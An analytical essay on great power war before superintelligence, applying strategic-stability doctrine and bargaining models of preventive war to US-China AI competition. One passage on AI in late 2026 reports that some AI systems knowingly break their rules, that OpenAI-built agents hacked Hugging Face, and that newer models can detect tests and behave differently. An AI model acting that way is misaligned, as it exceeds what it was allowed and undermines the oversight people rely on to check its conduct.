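# Great power war and the balance of power before superintelligence

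## Strategic stability, power transitions and superintelligence

A great power war is a direct war between two or more of the world's most powerful states. *Great power conflict*, a survey by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that such wars broke out about twice a century over the past five hundred years. The strongest states have not fought one another directly since 1945. The Second World War killed some 66 million people, and the states most likely to fight another war on that scale have nuclear weapons.

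Many analysts now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to shift power between states faster than earlier technologies did. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and about the United States and China, which lead the field. They disagree about whether great power war is most likely in the years just before superintelligence, while a rival can still stop the shift in power, or whether nuclear weapons keep it unlikely throughout. They also disagree about whether the contest will end in dominance, with one state able to dictate terms to the rest, or in power sharing, where several states keep enough power or guaranteed rights to prevent that. Both debates draw heavily on older work about nuclear strategy and about why rising and declining states fight.

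The historical rate of two great power wars a century gives a rough baseline of about a 2 per cent chance each year. From this, 80,000 Hours calculates an 80 per cent chance of at least one such war over 80 years. By the same arithmetic, the world had only about a 20 per cent chance of avoiding one in the eight decades after 1945. That it did so is some, though not very strong, evidence that the danger has fallen. The 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three, compared with about 42 per cent for 2023 to 2050 at the historical rate. An aggregated forecast from June 2023 gave a 17 per cent chance of war between the United States and China before 2035. The baseline spreads the risk evenly over the years, so it cannot show whether the risk is higher around a change in power.

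### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union set out its elements in a joint statement of 1 June 1990, in which they committed to seeking agreements that "improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike" and establish a suitable relationship between offensive and defensive weapons (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990).

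Strategic stability depends on nuclear forces that can survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. A disarming strike is an attack that destroys or disables a state's nuclear forces before it can use them. A state with a second-strike capability has little to fear from such a strike and little reason to fire early in a crisis, and its rival has little reason to attempt one. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper against racing to superintelligence, says that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing a major American city to do so.

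The 1990 statement also committed both sides to put fewer warheads on each missile, which makes a disarming first strike harder. Suppose each side has 100 missiles carrying ten warheads apiece, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one missile in its silo. Twenty missiles are then enough to destroy all 100 of the other side's, and the attacker still has 80 in reserve. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker has. Missile defences can also make it more tempting to strike first, because a shield too thin to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a disarming strike.

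Analysts commonly divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war looks close. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it, but the pilot turned back in time. If either government had believed that the side that fired first would end up better off, a mistake like that could have been enough to start a war.

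Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by building more. Crisis stability and arms-race stability can each exist without the other. Rivals whose submarines are safe from attack may still spend heavily on missile defence, and a treaty may freeze the number of missiles while leaving all of them exposed. The 1990 statement covers both kinds of stability without naming them. Its promises about first strikes concern crises, while its promise to exchange information each January on planned changes to the arsenals concerns the arms race, since a government that knows its rival's plans has less reason to build for the worst case. The two governments also listed "unexpected technological breakthrough" with accident, miscalculation and terrorism among the things that might lead to nuclear war, and this is the part of the statement most relevant to superintelligence.

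After the 1990 text, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin issued another statement on strategic stability, the *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (1994), which took stock of American and Russian arms reductions after the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman's claim that the 1990 text is the only formal agreement on the subject to date is therefore too strong.

The American and Soviet arsenals were broadly similar in size, but China's is much smaller than America's. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which rests on mutual vulnerability. It requires only that each side could still do the other unacceptable harm, even if their arsenals differ in size. The paper covers the idea in one sentence and draws on American studies of Chinese writing, so it is thin evidence of what Beijing would do in a crisis. Still, a state with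 few missiles has less to spare, so a technology that helped an enemy find missiles, or intercept those that survived a first strike, would endanger its deterrent sooner than it would a large one.

### Why fear can lead to war

A state that arms for its own safety can make its neighbours less safe, and when they arm in reply it may end up worse off than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a Harvard collection of rivalries between rising and ruling powers, includes an example from the Thirty Years' War. Albrecht von Wallenstein, the Hapsburg emperor's general, feared that Sweden would intervene in Germany and planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as purely defensive. Gustavus Adolphus, the Swedish king, concluded that the Hapsburgs meant to contain Sweden and might soon cross its borders. In July 1630 he began the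 intervention that the fleet was supposed to prevent.

Gustavus told the Swedish parliament that it was best to act "pre-emptively", but in today's usage his war was closer to a preventive one, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. A preemptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent. Gustavus had warned his nobles in 1627 that the Catholic forces were coming nearer wave by wave, and he did not attack for another three years. Writers on AI also blur this distinction. Katzke and Futerman use "preemptive" for an attack on American data centres and chip factories before superintelligence exists, but such an attack would be preventive, since its purpose is to avoid later weakness.

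The distinction between preemption and preventive war matters for diplomacy. A government about to preempt may stand down once it learns that its rival's missiles are staying where they are, but that does little to reassure a government considering preventive war, which fears what its rival will be able to do in five years. This is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

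### What theories of power shifts predict

Balance-of-power theory is the oldest account of what causes great power war. *The War Ledger* (Organski and Kugler, 1981), which rejects the theory, summarizes it as the view that peace follows when great powers are roughly equal, and that large imbalances lead to war, with the stronger side the likely attacker. Every state wants as much power as it can get and will attack when it has a clear advantage, so weaker states form alliances to deny stronger ones that advantage. Alliances are central because the theory treats a state's own resources as nearly fixed, which means a state can grow much stronger only by gaining allies or detaching its enemy's. If the alliances fail to balance, an uncommitted power joins the weaker side, as many historians think Britain did in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Organski and Kugler doubt this, because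 a balancer that behaved like every other state in the theory would help one coalition crush the other and then subdue both.

Power transition theory, which Organski set out in 1958, reverses nearly all of this. He pictured world politics as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top and the other great powers just below. The dominant state and its friends built the international order and share out its benefits. A state that grows to full power later finds those benefits already allocated, and the older powers seldom give up more than a small part. If it is dissatisfied and strong enough to rival the dominant state, it may fight for a better place. War is therefore most likely near parity and least likely when one state is far ahead, and the weaker challenger is the likely attacker. In this theory, power comes mostly from growth at home, productivity and a government's ability to mobilise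 people and resources. The theory therefore fits AI more naturally than one built on alliances, since a state that automated its research and industry would grow stronger without gaining an ally.

Organski and Kugler concluded from their tests that the difference in growth between the dominant state and its challenger causes world wars, and they held that nuclear weapons change this less than people usually assume. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) collects the statistical studies by other researchers up to that time, whose findings conflict. Siverson and Tennefoss found an even distribution of power more peaceful, while Kim and Moul found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey got opposite results for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Maoz, and separately Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, found no significant relation. Mansfield found that war was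 least likely when power was distributed either very evenly or very unevenly.

Powell suggests that as a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which favours peace, but its rival knows this and demands more. To weigh these opposing effects, he built a model in which two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and either can break off and fight. Let q be state 1's current share, p its probability of winning a war, and c₁ and c₂ the costs of war to states 1 and 2. The winner takes all the territory, so state 1 can expect p − c₁ from fighting. If each state values territory in proportion to its size, state 1 prefers war to the status quo only when p − q is greater than c₁, and state 2 only when q − p is greater than c₂.

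In the model, the risk of war depends on the gap between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning and 90 per cent of the territory has no reason to fight. A state with a 50 per cent chance and only 10 per cent of the territory has a strong reason to fight unless war is very costly. Even then, the two sides would settle if each knew the other's payoffs exactly, so war comes from uncertainty about how willing the opponent is to use force. The probability of war is zero while the gap is small and generally rises as the gap widens. Balance-of-power theory is therefore right only when the existing division of territory is even. The model fits Organski's emphasis on dissatisfied challengers better than his claim that preponderance keeps the peace.

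Powell admits that his model holds the distribution of power fixed, and leaves the effects of a shift to later work. This seriously limits how well the model applies to AI, but its result still suggests a possible source of conflict. AI could change the distribution of power within a few years, while borders, alliances and seats in international bodies change slowly. A gap would open between the two unless governments renegotiated at the same speed.

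In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Copeland explains major wars mainly by shifts in power over time. He argues that the state most likely to start one is strong now but expects to decline. By his account, classical realists and neorealists instead blame dominant states, while hegemonic stability theorists blame rising ones. A declining state's leaders consider how their military power compares with the rival's today, how far it will fall if they do nothing, and how certain that fall is. They also consider whether tough measures could halt the decline, how much those measures would raise the risk of an unintended war, and whether the rival would attack once it had risen.

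A declining state therefore has choices short of war. It can reassure its rival, do nothing, try to deter or contain it, or provoke a crisis in the hope of winning concessions. In Copeland's account, a declining state often moves gradually towards the harder options, accepting a greater risk of accidental war with each step. Its willingness to start a war also depends on the number of great powers. If there are only two, it may attack even when it is merely its rival's equal. It needs a marked superiority when there are several, since it may have to fight more than one of them or leave the others to profit from its exhaustion.

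### Allison's sixteen cases

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known attempt to count such rivalries. He named the danger "Thucydides's Trap" after the Greek historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. His project at the Belfer Center found sixteen cases over the past five hundred years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

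The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains how the researchers chose their cases. They began by going through standard histories and noting every competition between a major rising power and a major ruling power. Where leading accounts differed significantly, they used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to decide between them. They counted as war any military conflict with at least 1,000 deaths a year. Of the 95 wars between states since 1816 in the dataset they used, six met their criteria. They argue that the standard problems of selection bias do not arise because they aimed to include every case rather than a sample.

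That argument is hard to accept as it stands. The researchers concede that there is no agreed measure of national power, so deciding which states were "rising" and which were "ruling" requires judgment. Histories of great power rivalry may also focus on the rivalries that ended in war, in which case a list compiled from them would contain too many wars. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, accuses Allison of selection bias, unclear definitions and leaving out other variables that might explain the wars. Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and produced a different list of 21 cases. They excluded three from their calculation, among them the wars between France and the Hapsburgs, because they judged that these were about religion or dynastic succession and had no bearing on the United States and China today. That left 18.

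The sample is also small. On a standard calculation, twelve wars in sixteen cases is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent, and that treats the cases as independent, although the Hapsburgs appear in three of the first four. The two rivalries in the file after 1945, including the Cold War, both passed without war between the rivals. The count therefore does not support a 75 per cent estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. Allison's project comes close to inviting that reading. The Belfer Center's page for his book, *Destined for War*, calls war "the most likely outcome" of such a rivalry, but then says that the point is to prevent the future, not to predict it.

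The individual cases are more informative than the overall count. No single theory correctly predicts the attacker in all of the first three cases that ended in war. Francis I of France, the ruling power, had his allies invade Hapsburg lands because he feared encirclement, which largely fits Copeland's theory. The Ottoman sultan Suleiman and Gustavus Adolphus each led a rising power and attacked the established one, which fits Organski's theory better, though Gustavus acted from fear as well as ambition.

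The earliest case ended in power sharing. Portugal had led the world in exploration until Columbus's voyage of 1492 made Spain a serious rival for overseas empire, and the two came close to war. In 1494 they signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which drew a line through the Atlantic and gave each of them one side. The treaty held even after further exploration showed that Spain had got much the better share of the Americas. Neither crown could easily afford to fight, and both remembered an earlier war that had ended in stalemate. The Belfer Center gives most weight to the pope, who had drawn the original line and could excommunicate a monarch who defied him, whereas the United States and China have no such authority above them.

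### The AI terms, and the state of AI in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which many authors call artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI well beyond that level. Transformative AI is any AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever kind of system it is.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several feedback loops that could drive one. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and help factories make more of them, and each gain would speed up the next. The paper quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate that a century's worth of technological progress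 in a decade "seems likely" if developers keep scaling AI up without an agreement to slow down. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

As of October 2026 superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility, and researchers disagree on whether AGI has arrived. Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect it within a decade and a few think it is already here, while researchers in a large 2023 survey gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems, which Rendall and colleagues describe as arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. Control has lagged behind, and some systems knowingly break the rules that constrain them. The paper cites inquiries into an incident in summer 2026 in which agents built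 by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The newest models can also often tell a test from real use, and sometimes behave differently when they do. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could come in three to five years if models keep improving with scale, as many leaders at frontier laboratories expect, though other researchers are more sceptical. He describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States ahead of China and everyone else far behind.

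The speed of AI progress affects how the contest between states might end. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as earlier general technologies did, other states can probably keep up, as Katzke and Futerman argue, and power stays divided. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities jumped very quickly and undermined its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Analysts use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that lets one actor impose its will on all others and keep that position.

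Speed also complicates the older theories of war, because AI could quickly change which state is rising. For decades China has been the rising power, with an economy growing faster than the American one. If AI lets the United States pull away, Organski's theory predicts less danger of war, since one state is again far ahead. Balance-of-power theory predicts more danger, with the United States as the likelier attacker. On Copeland's theory the danger may also rise, but China is the likelier attacker because it would be facing decline. If China instead closes the gap in AI, Organski's theory predicts danger near parity, balance-of-power theory predicts greater safety, and Copeland's theory implies that the United States is the likelier attacker.

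Each of these predictions depends on leaders noticing the shift. Organski and Kugler grant that changes in power only partly explain why wars begin, since leaders who perceive no threat will not choose to fight. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains hypothetical, but would be much more willing to risk war once a rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

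## The view that the danger of war peaks before superintelligence

Some people think war is most likely in the last years before superintelligence, because a government that saw a rival's AI enter an intelligence explosion would have limited time to act. It could attack the rival's data centres and chip factories to stop the rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but once the rival had that advantage, an attack would fail. This deadline is not enough to explain a war, because both governments would lose a great deal by fighting and should prefer almost any deal. People who hold this view therefore also have to explain why the governments would fail to reach one.

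### Why the deal fails

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave what has become the standard answer. War destroys lives and wealth, so the two sides could agree in advance on what the fighting would settle and share the savings. If one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, both do better by giving it about 70 per cent of what is at stake and staying at peace. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find, or could not keep, a bargain that both preferred. It is not enough to say that a state fights because it expects to gain, because no world government stops it, or because its rival is growing.

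Fearon finds two good explanations for war. The first is private information about strength and resolve, which governments cannot simply share because each has reason to bluff. This is also the source of war in Powell's 1996 model. The second is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between governments that agree about their relative strength. Fearon is less convinced by the explanation that some prizes are indivisible, since states can usually add side payments or take turns. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) addresses the shifting power that his earlier model left out and treats even indivisible prizes as commitment problems. Two states that cannot split a prize could draw lots for it and avoid the damage of a war. They fight because neither can trust the other to accept losing the draw.

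The usual account of preventive war is that a declining state attacks now because it expects the rising state to attack it later. Fearon thinks this ignores an obvious alternative to war. The rising state does not want to fight while it is weak, so it should offer concessions, now and in the future, generous enough to make an attack pointless. But the declining state has little reason to trust a promise of concessions in ten years, because by then the rising state will have nothing to fear from breaking it.

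This can happen even if neither state is greedy, mistaken or secretive. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an invasion. China might be quite sure that a United States with superintelligence would never bomb it, and still fear the terms Washington could then set on Taiwan, trade and China's own AI.

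Fearon's model has a rising state, A, and a declining one, B. Each year A demands a share of a benefit worth 1, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole benefit for good. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first year and rises to p₂ in the second, where it stays. Both states count a payoff next year as worth δ times the same payoff this year. Let c be what a war costs B. From the second year on, A demands p₂ + c(1 − δ), which is just little enough to keep B from fighting. The most A can do for B beforehand is to demand nothing at all in the first year. B still prefers to attack at once if

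δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war. B also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting later rather than giving in, A would gain nothing by growing stronger, and B would have no need to attack now.

Powell adds that the shift has to be large and fast. A rising state can keep its rival from attacking by offering it the benefits that war would destroy, but if power shifts by more in one period than those benefits can offset, no believable offer is big enough. In his model, if war destroys a fraction d of the benefits and both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when the rising state's chance of victory is about to increase by more than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the increase must exceed 25 percentage points. If the two states start with equal chances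 of victory, the rising state's chance can increase by only 50 points, so the declining state would not gain by starting a war that destroyed more than a third of the benefits.

Economic growth seldom shifts power between large states by 25 points in a generation. Superintelligence might do so in a year or two, at least if it arrives in the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require. A theory developed for industrial economies and territorial disputes therefore seems to apply especially strongly to AI.

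### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong states divide a yearly benefit of 1, and next year's payoffs count for nine tenths of this year's. The whole benefit for ever is then worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and an even chance of winning it is worth 5, so war now is worth 5 − c to the declining state. If that state stays at peace, its rival will have superintelligence next year, and the declining state will get nothing from then on. The most the rival can offer before then is the whole of this year's benefit, which is 1. The declining state therefore fights if 5 − c is greater than 1, which means it would attack whenever c is below 4, even if the war were going to destroy three quarters of what it hoped to win.

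Subjugation may also harm the state beyond the loss of every future benefit, through occupation or the end of its political system. If this further harm equals L next year, peace is worth only 1 − 0.9L, and the threshold for war rises to 4 + 0.9L.

But no government will be certain that any of this is coming. Let q be the probability that the shift happens, and suppose that otherwise the two states remain equal, which is worth 5 to each of them from next year on. The declining state then attacks if the cost is below 4 + 0.9qL − 4.5(1 − q), where 4.5 is next year's 5 after discounting. The table gives values of this threshold.

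| Probability of the shift (q) | No extra harm from subjugation (L = 0) | Severe extra harm (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 13 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 6.25 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | no attack at any cost | 0.85 |

If the probability is 20 per cent and subjugation does no extra harm, a strike is worthwhile only if the state's losses from war would be very small. Below about 11 per cent, the state would not attack even if war caused it no losses, because it would give up this year's concessions for too little in return. With L at 10, the same 20 per cent chance justifies a war with losses of 2.2, nearly half the value of the state's even share.

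The size of L matters most when nuclear weapons are involved. A full nuclear exchange might destroy everything a state has, which in this example means a c of at least 5. The threshold never rises above 4 when L is zero, so a state that only wanted its share of the benefits would never start such a war. A state would start one only if its leaders believed that life under a rival's superintelligence was worse than having nothing.

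The example adds L and q to Fearon's model. More importantly, in Fearon's model the declining state can still threaten to fight after the shift, so A has to leave it something each year. In the example, superintelligence removes that threat and A leaves nothing. Setting p₂ to 1 in Fearon's inequality does not reproduce this case, because A's demand would then exceed the whole benefit. The threshold of 4 comes from capping the demand at 1.

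A shift in power can lead to war even if it falls far short of complete dominance. With the same discounting and an even start, Fearon's inequality predicts no war if A's chance of winning rises to 55 per cent. If it rises to 58 per cent, B attacks when c is below 2.2, and at 60 per cent the threshold is 4, as high as for a total shift. B does so badly because A makes all the demands and can take from B whatever B would lose by fighting. In Powell's version the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps what both sides save by staying at peace. A total shift then leads to war only if c is below about 1.4. But if superintelligence let its owner conquer at almost no cost, peace would save nothing for B to keep, and the threshold would return to 4.

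The exact numbers depend heavily on who makes the offers, which no one can know in advance. But in both versions, a state that expects a large, sudden loss of power may prefer even a destructive war to peace.

### Why the attack would come late, but not too late

So far the declining state has been choosing in the last year before the shift. Suppose instead that superintelligence is five years away and that the two militaries stay equal until then. If the state takes its half share this year and attacks next year, it gets 0.5 + 0.9(5 − c), or 5 − 0.9c, which is better than the 5 − c it would get by attacking now. Waiting delays the cost of the war and gives up nothing. The same will be true next year, so the state should wait until the last year in which an attack would still work. This is the best reason to expect the danger to peak, rather than rise steadily from the moment anyone takes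 superintelligence seriously.

But a state will not know which year is its last chance to attack. Suppose there is a one in five chance that its rival passes the point of no return before next year without anyone noticing. An attack that means a loss of 1 for the attacker is then worth 4 today, while waiting a year is worth only about 3.4. A gradual loss of military strength along the way would also make waiting less attractive. Uncertainty about the deadline therefore gives the state a reason to attack earlier and spreads the danger over a longer period, all of it still before superintelligence.

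After the balance of power shifts, the motive for preventive war disappears. Katzke and Futerman reason that if other states can still deter the owner of a superintelligence, the superintelligence never gave it a decisive military advantage. The argument for a peak therefore depends on that advantage. If superintelligence is powerful but not decisive, the great powers will go on competing with their deterrents intact, and the argument does not imply that the years afterwards will be safer than the years before.

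An attack also has to achieve something lasting. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that none of the existing versions of the theory explains how fighting ends the commitment problem. Unless it destroys its enemy, a state that wins a round of fighting may face the same fear again a few years later. This is a serious problem in the case of AI, because bombs destroy chips and buildings but not research. If a strike gave the declining state only five more years of even shares, it would be worth about 2.05 rather than 5, and the threshold in the simplest version of the example would fall from 4 to about 1.05. A state might still accept a minor act of sabotage on those terms, but hardly a major war.

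Even at the peak, war would be far from certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, and it compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon himself doubts that German leaders' fear of Russia's growth caused the war in 1914 on its own, but he thinks it made them more willing to take risks.

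### If racing makes sense, so might attacking

Katzke and Futerman use the preventive argument against Americans who want to race to superintelligence. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both hold, China and Russia also know about the advantage, and they have every reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival. Advocates of racing have done little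 to reassure them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

Katzke and Futerman have in mind a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or possibly tactical nuclear weapons, not an all-out nuclear war, which would make no sense as a way to avoid losing a nuclear deterrent. The attacker would hope to destroy enough to wipe out the American lead, and would bet that the United States would not risk its own cities by escalating. The option of a non-nuclear attack may even raise the danger, since such an attack looks less likely to provoke full retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to radically transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a war game don't risk real cities, so I don't expect to learn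 much from it about how real governments weigh escalation.

Better security would not solve the racing state's problems. If foreign spies can steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), rivals keep pace and the state gains nothing by racing. If they cannot, rivals who are falling behind have more reason to use force. Tight security also tends to concentrate the work in a few places, so a single attack would do more damage.

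Katzke and Futerman allow that a state could race without a serious risk of war under three conditions. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the state has no need to race them. Second, the state might conceal how close it was, but its power use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal this, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Third, its rivals might think their own chances of winning were good enough to keep racing, but this requires a race so close that no one could slow down for safety without risking a loss.

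This argument works well against anyone who is certain that superintelligence will be decisive, but less well against people who only think it possible. A government may think a decisive superintelligence likely enough to justify spending a hundred billion dollars, but not nearly likely enough to justify bombing a nuclear power. In the worked example, a state that saw a 10 per cent chance of a total shift, with no further harm from subjugation, would never attack, but it might well fund a research programme as insurance. Two such governments could race for years without coming close to war. The danger would grow as new evidence raised the probability, so it would again peak late.

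Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

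That low bar comes from the low payoff for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set the payoff low because they think a winner would first have to survive the risk of war, then keep control of its own superintelligence and stop the few people in charge of it from taking over the country. A leader who dismissed those dangers might put the payoff at 9 instead of 2, and would then need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the rival would hold back. If the payoff is above 10, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

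### How likely the advantage has to be

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem the more worrying. When states keep treaties, they do so partly because they would lose trade, allies and reputation by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could by definition ignore such losses, so no treaty it had signed earlier would restrain it. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons, or undermine other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

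In his view, other countries could tolerate a foreign superintelligence if its owner could somehow guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. They would find that far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. The same fear of an unrestrained winner underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

Delaney thinks that more common knowledge about the most advanced AI would probably make war less likely, but admits it could backfire if a government learned something that frightened it. He thinks credible commitments would reduce the risk most. He mentions lie detection good enough to test leaders' sincerity, and superintelligence that refuses to help its owner disempower other nations, but he calls the problem very difficult.

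In informal comments, two readers of his post disputed its premise. One had looked into the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, mainly because undermining an enemy's ability to retaliate is so hard. The other expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product whose military uses emerged gradually, more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. If the chance of a decisive advantage is 50 per cent, the declining state in the worked example attacks if the damage it would suffer from war is below 1.75, or below 6.25 if it dreads subjugation. If the chance is 10 per cent, it either never attacks or attacks only if the damage is below 0.85. Delaney's estimate also assumes that a single state gets superintelligence, so a government deciding today would have to discount it further.

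### Ambiguity or speed

A preventive war over superintelligence could happen without any misunderstanding. Other routes to war begin with a misunderstanding, and they have led to a dispute about whether a faster race would be safer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains essays on both sides, commissioned by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In another essay in the collection, Fearon doubts that AGI will free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

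Kreps attributes the danger to ambiguity in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or how they intend to use it. Missiles can be hard to hide, but progress in AI lies in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. A government that is unsure of its rivals' progress may assume the worst and strike early rather than fall behind. Her precedent is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would rather get through such a period quickly, because the longer it lasts, the more chances there are for a fatal mistake.

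Kreps adds the condition that rivals must be able to follow each other's progress. Published test results and disclosures about new models and the scale of computing would be enough, and rivals would not have to hand over the models themselves. AGI might then help to keep the peace. She imagines governments and companies running crisis simulations on separate systems with shared protocols, to forecast how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences would give diplomats something to work from.

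Her argument depends heavily on her assumptions about time and openness. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would mean a long and dangerous wait. But researchers already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so the wait may be short whatever governments do. She also concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose ground. Without transparency, governments would know no more than before and have less time to think.

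Brundage attributes the danger of war to the speed of AI progress. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. During the Cold War, the superpowers had a long time to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike at once, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though by the usual definition it is preventive.

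His evidence of haste comes mostly from companies. AI developers sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too readily. These examples support his claim that competition leads to corner-cutting, but they are much weaker evidence that governments under the same pressure would go to war.

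Fearon's two mechanisms help sort out the dispute, because Kreps's remedy suits only one of them. Private information can cause wars. In early 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack to convince them might have ruined it.

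A state with advanced AI could be in the same position. If its systems had found a way to disable an enemy's command networks, it could not prove this without giving the enemy a chance to fix the vulnerability. Delaney notes that satellite images reveal the capacity of a data centre but not what is running inside it, and that developers may start keeping their best models to themselves for longer. Good spies would reduce this uncertainty. The kind of openness that Kreps wants would also reduce it, as long as the information was reassuring.

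Openness about AI might not make war less likely. In Fearon's model, preventive war happens even though both states agree about who is gaining power, and partly because they agree. Powell makes a related point about the 1930s. Britain was at first deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions, but as it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Openness could likewise calm two governments that had overrated each other's AI, but alarm two that had underrated it. Moving faster would shorten the ambiguous period that worries Kreps, but a faster shift in power also makes it harder to prevent war through concessions. Kreps's proposal therefore looks strongest if superintelligence turns out not to be decisive, and Brundage's worry looks strongest if it turns out to be.

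Speed also leaves leaders less time to decide, which matters most when striking first is a large advantage. Fearon compares states in that position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. No peaceful settlement is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell sees this as another sudden shift in power, since a state that keeps negotiating gives its enemy the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that leaders have reasoned this way, even in extreme cases such as July 1914. He thinks a first-strike advantage is dangerous mainly because it leaves less room for a settlement, which makes bluffs and misjudgements more likely to lead to war.

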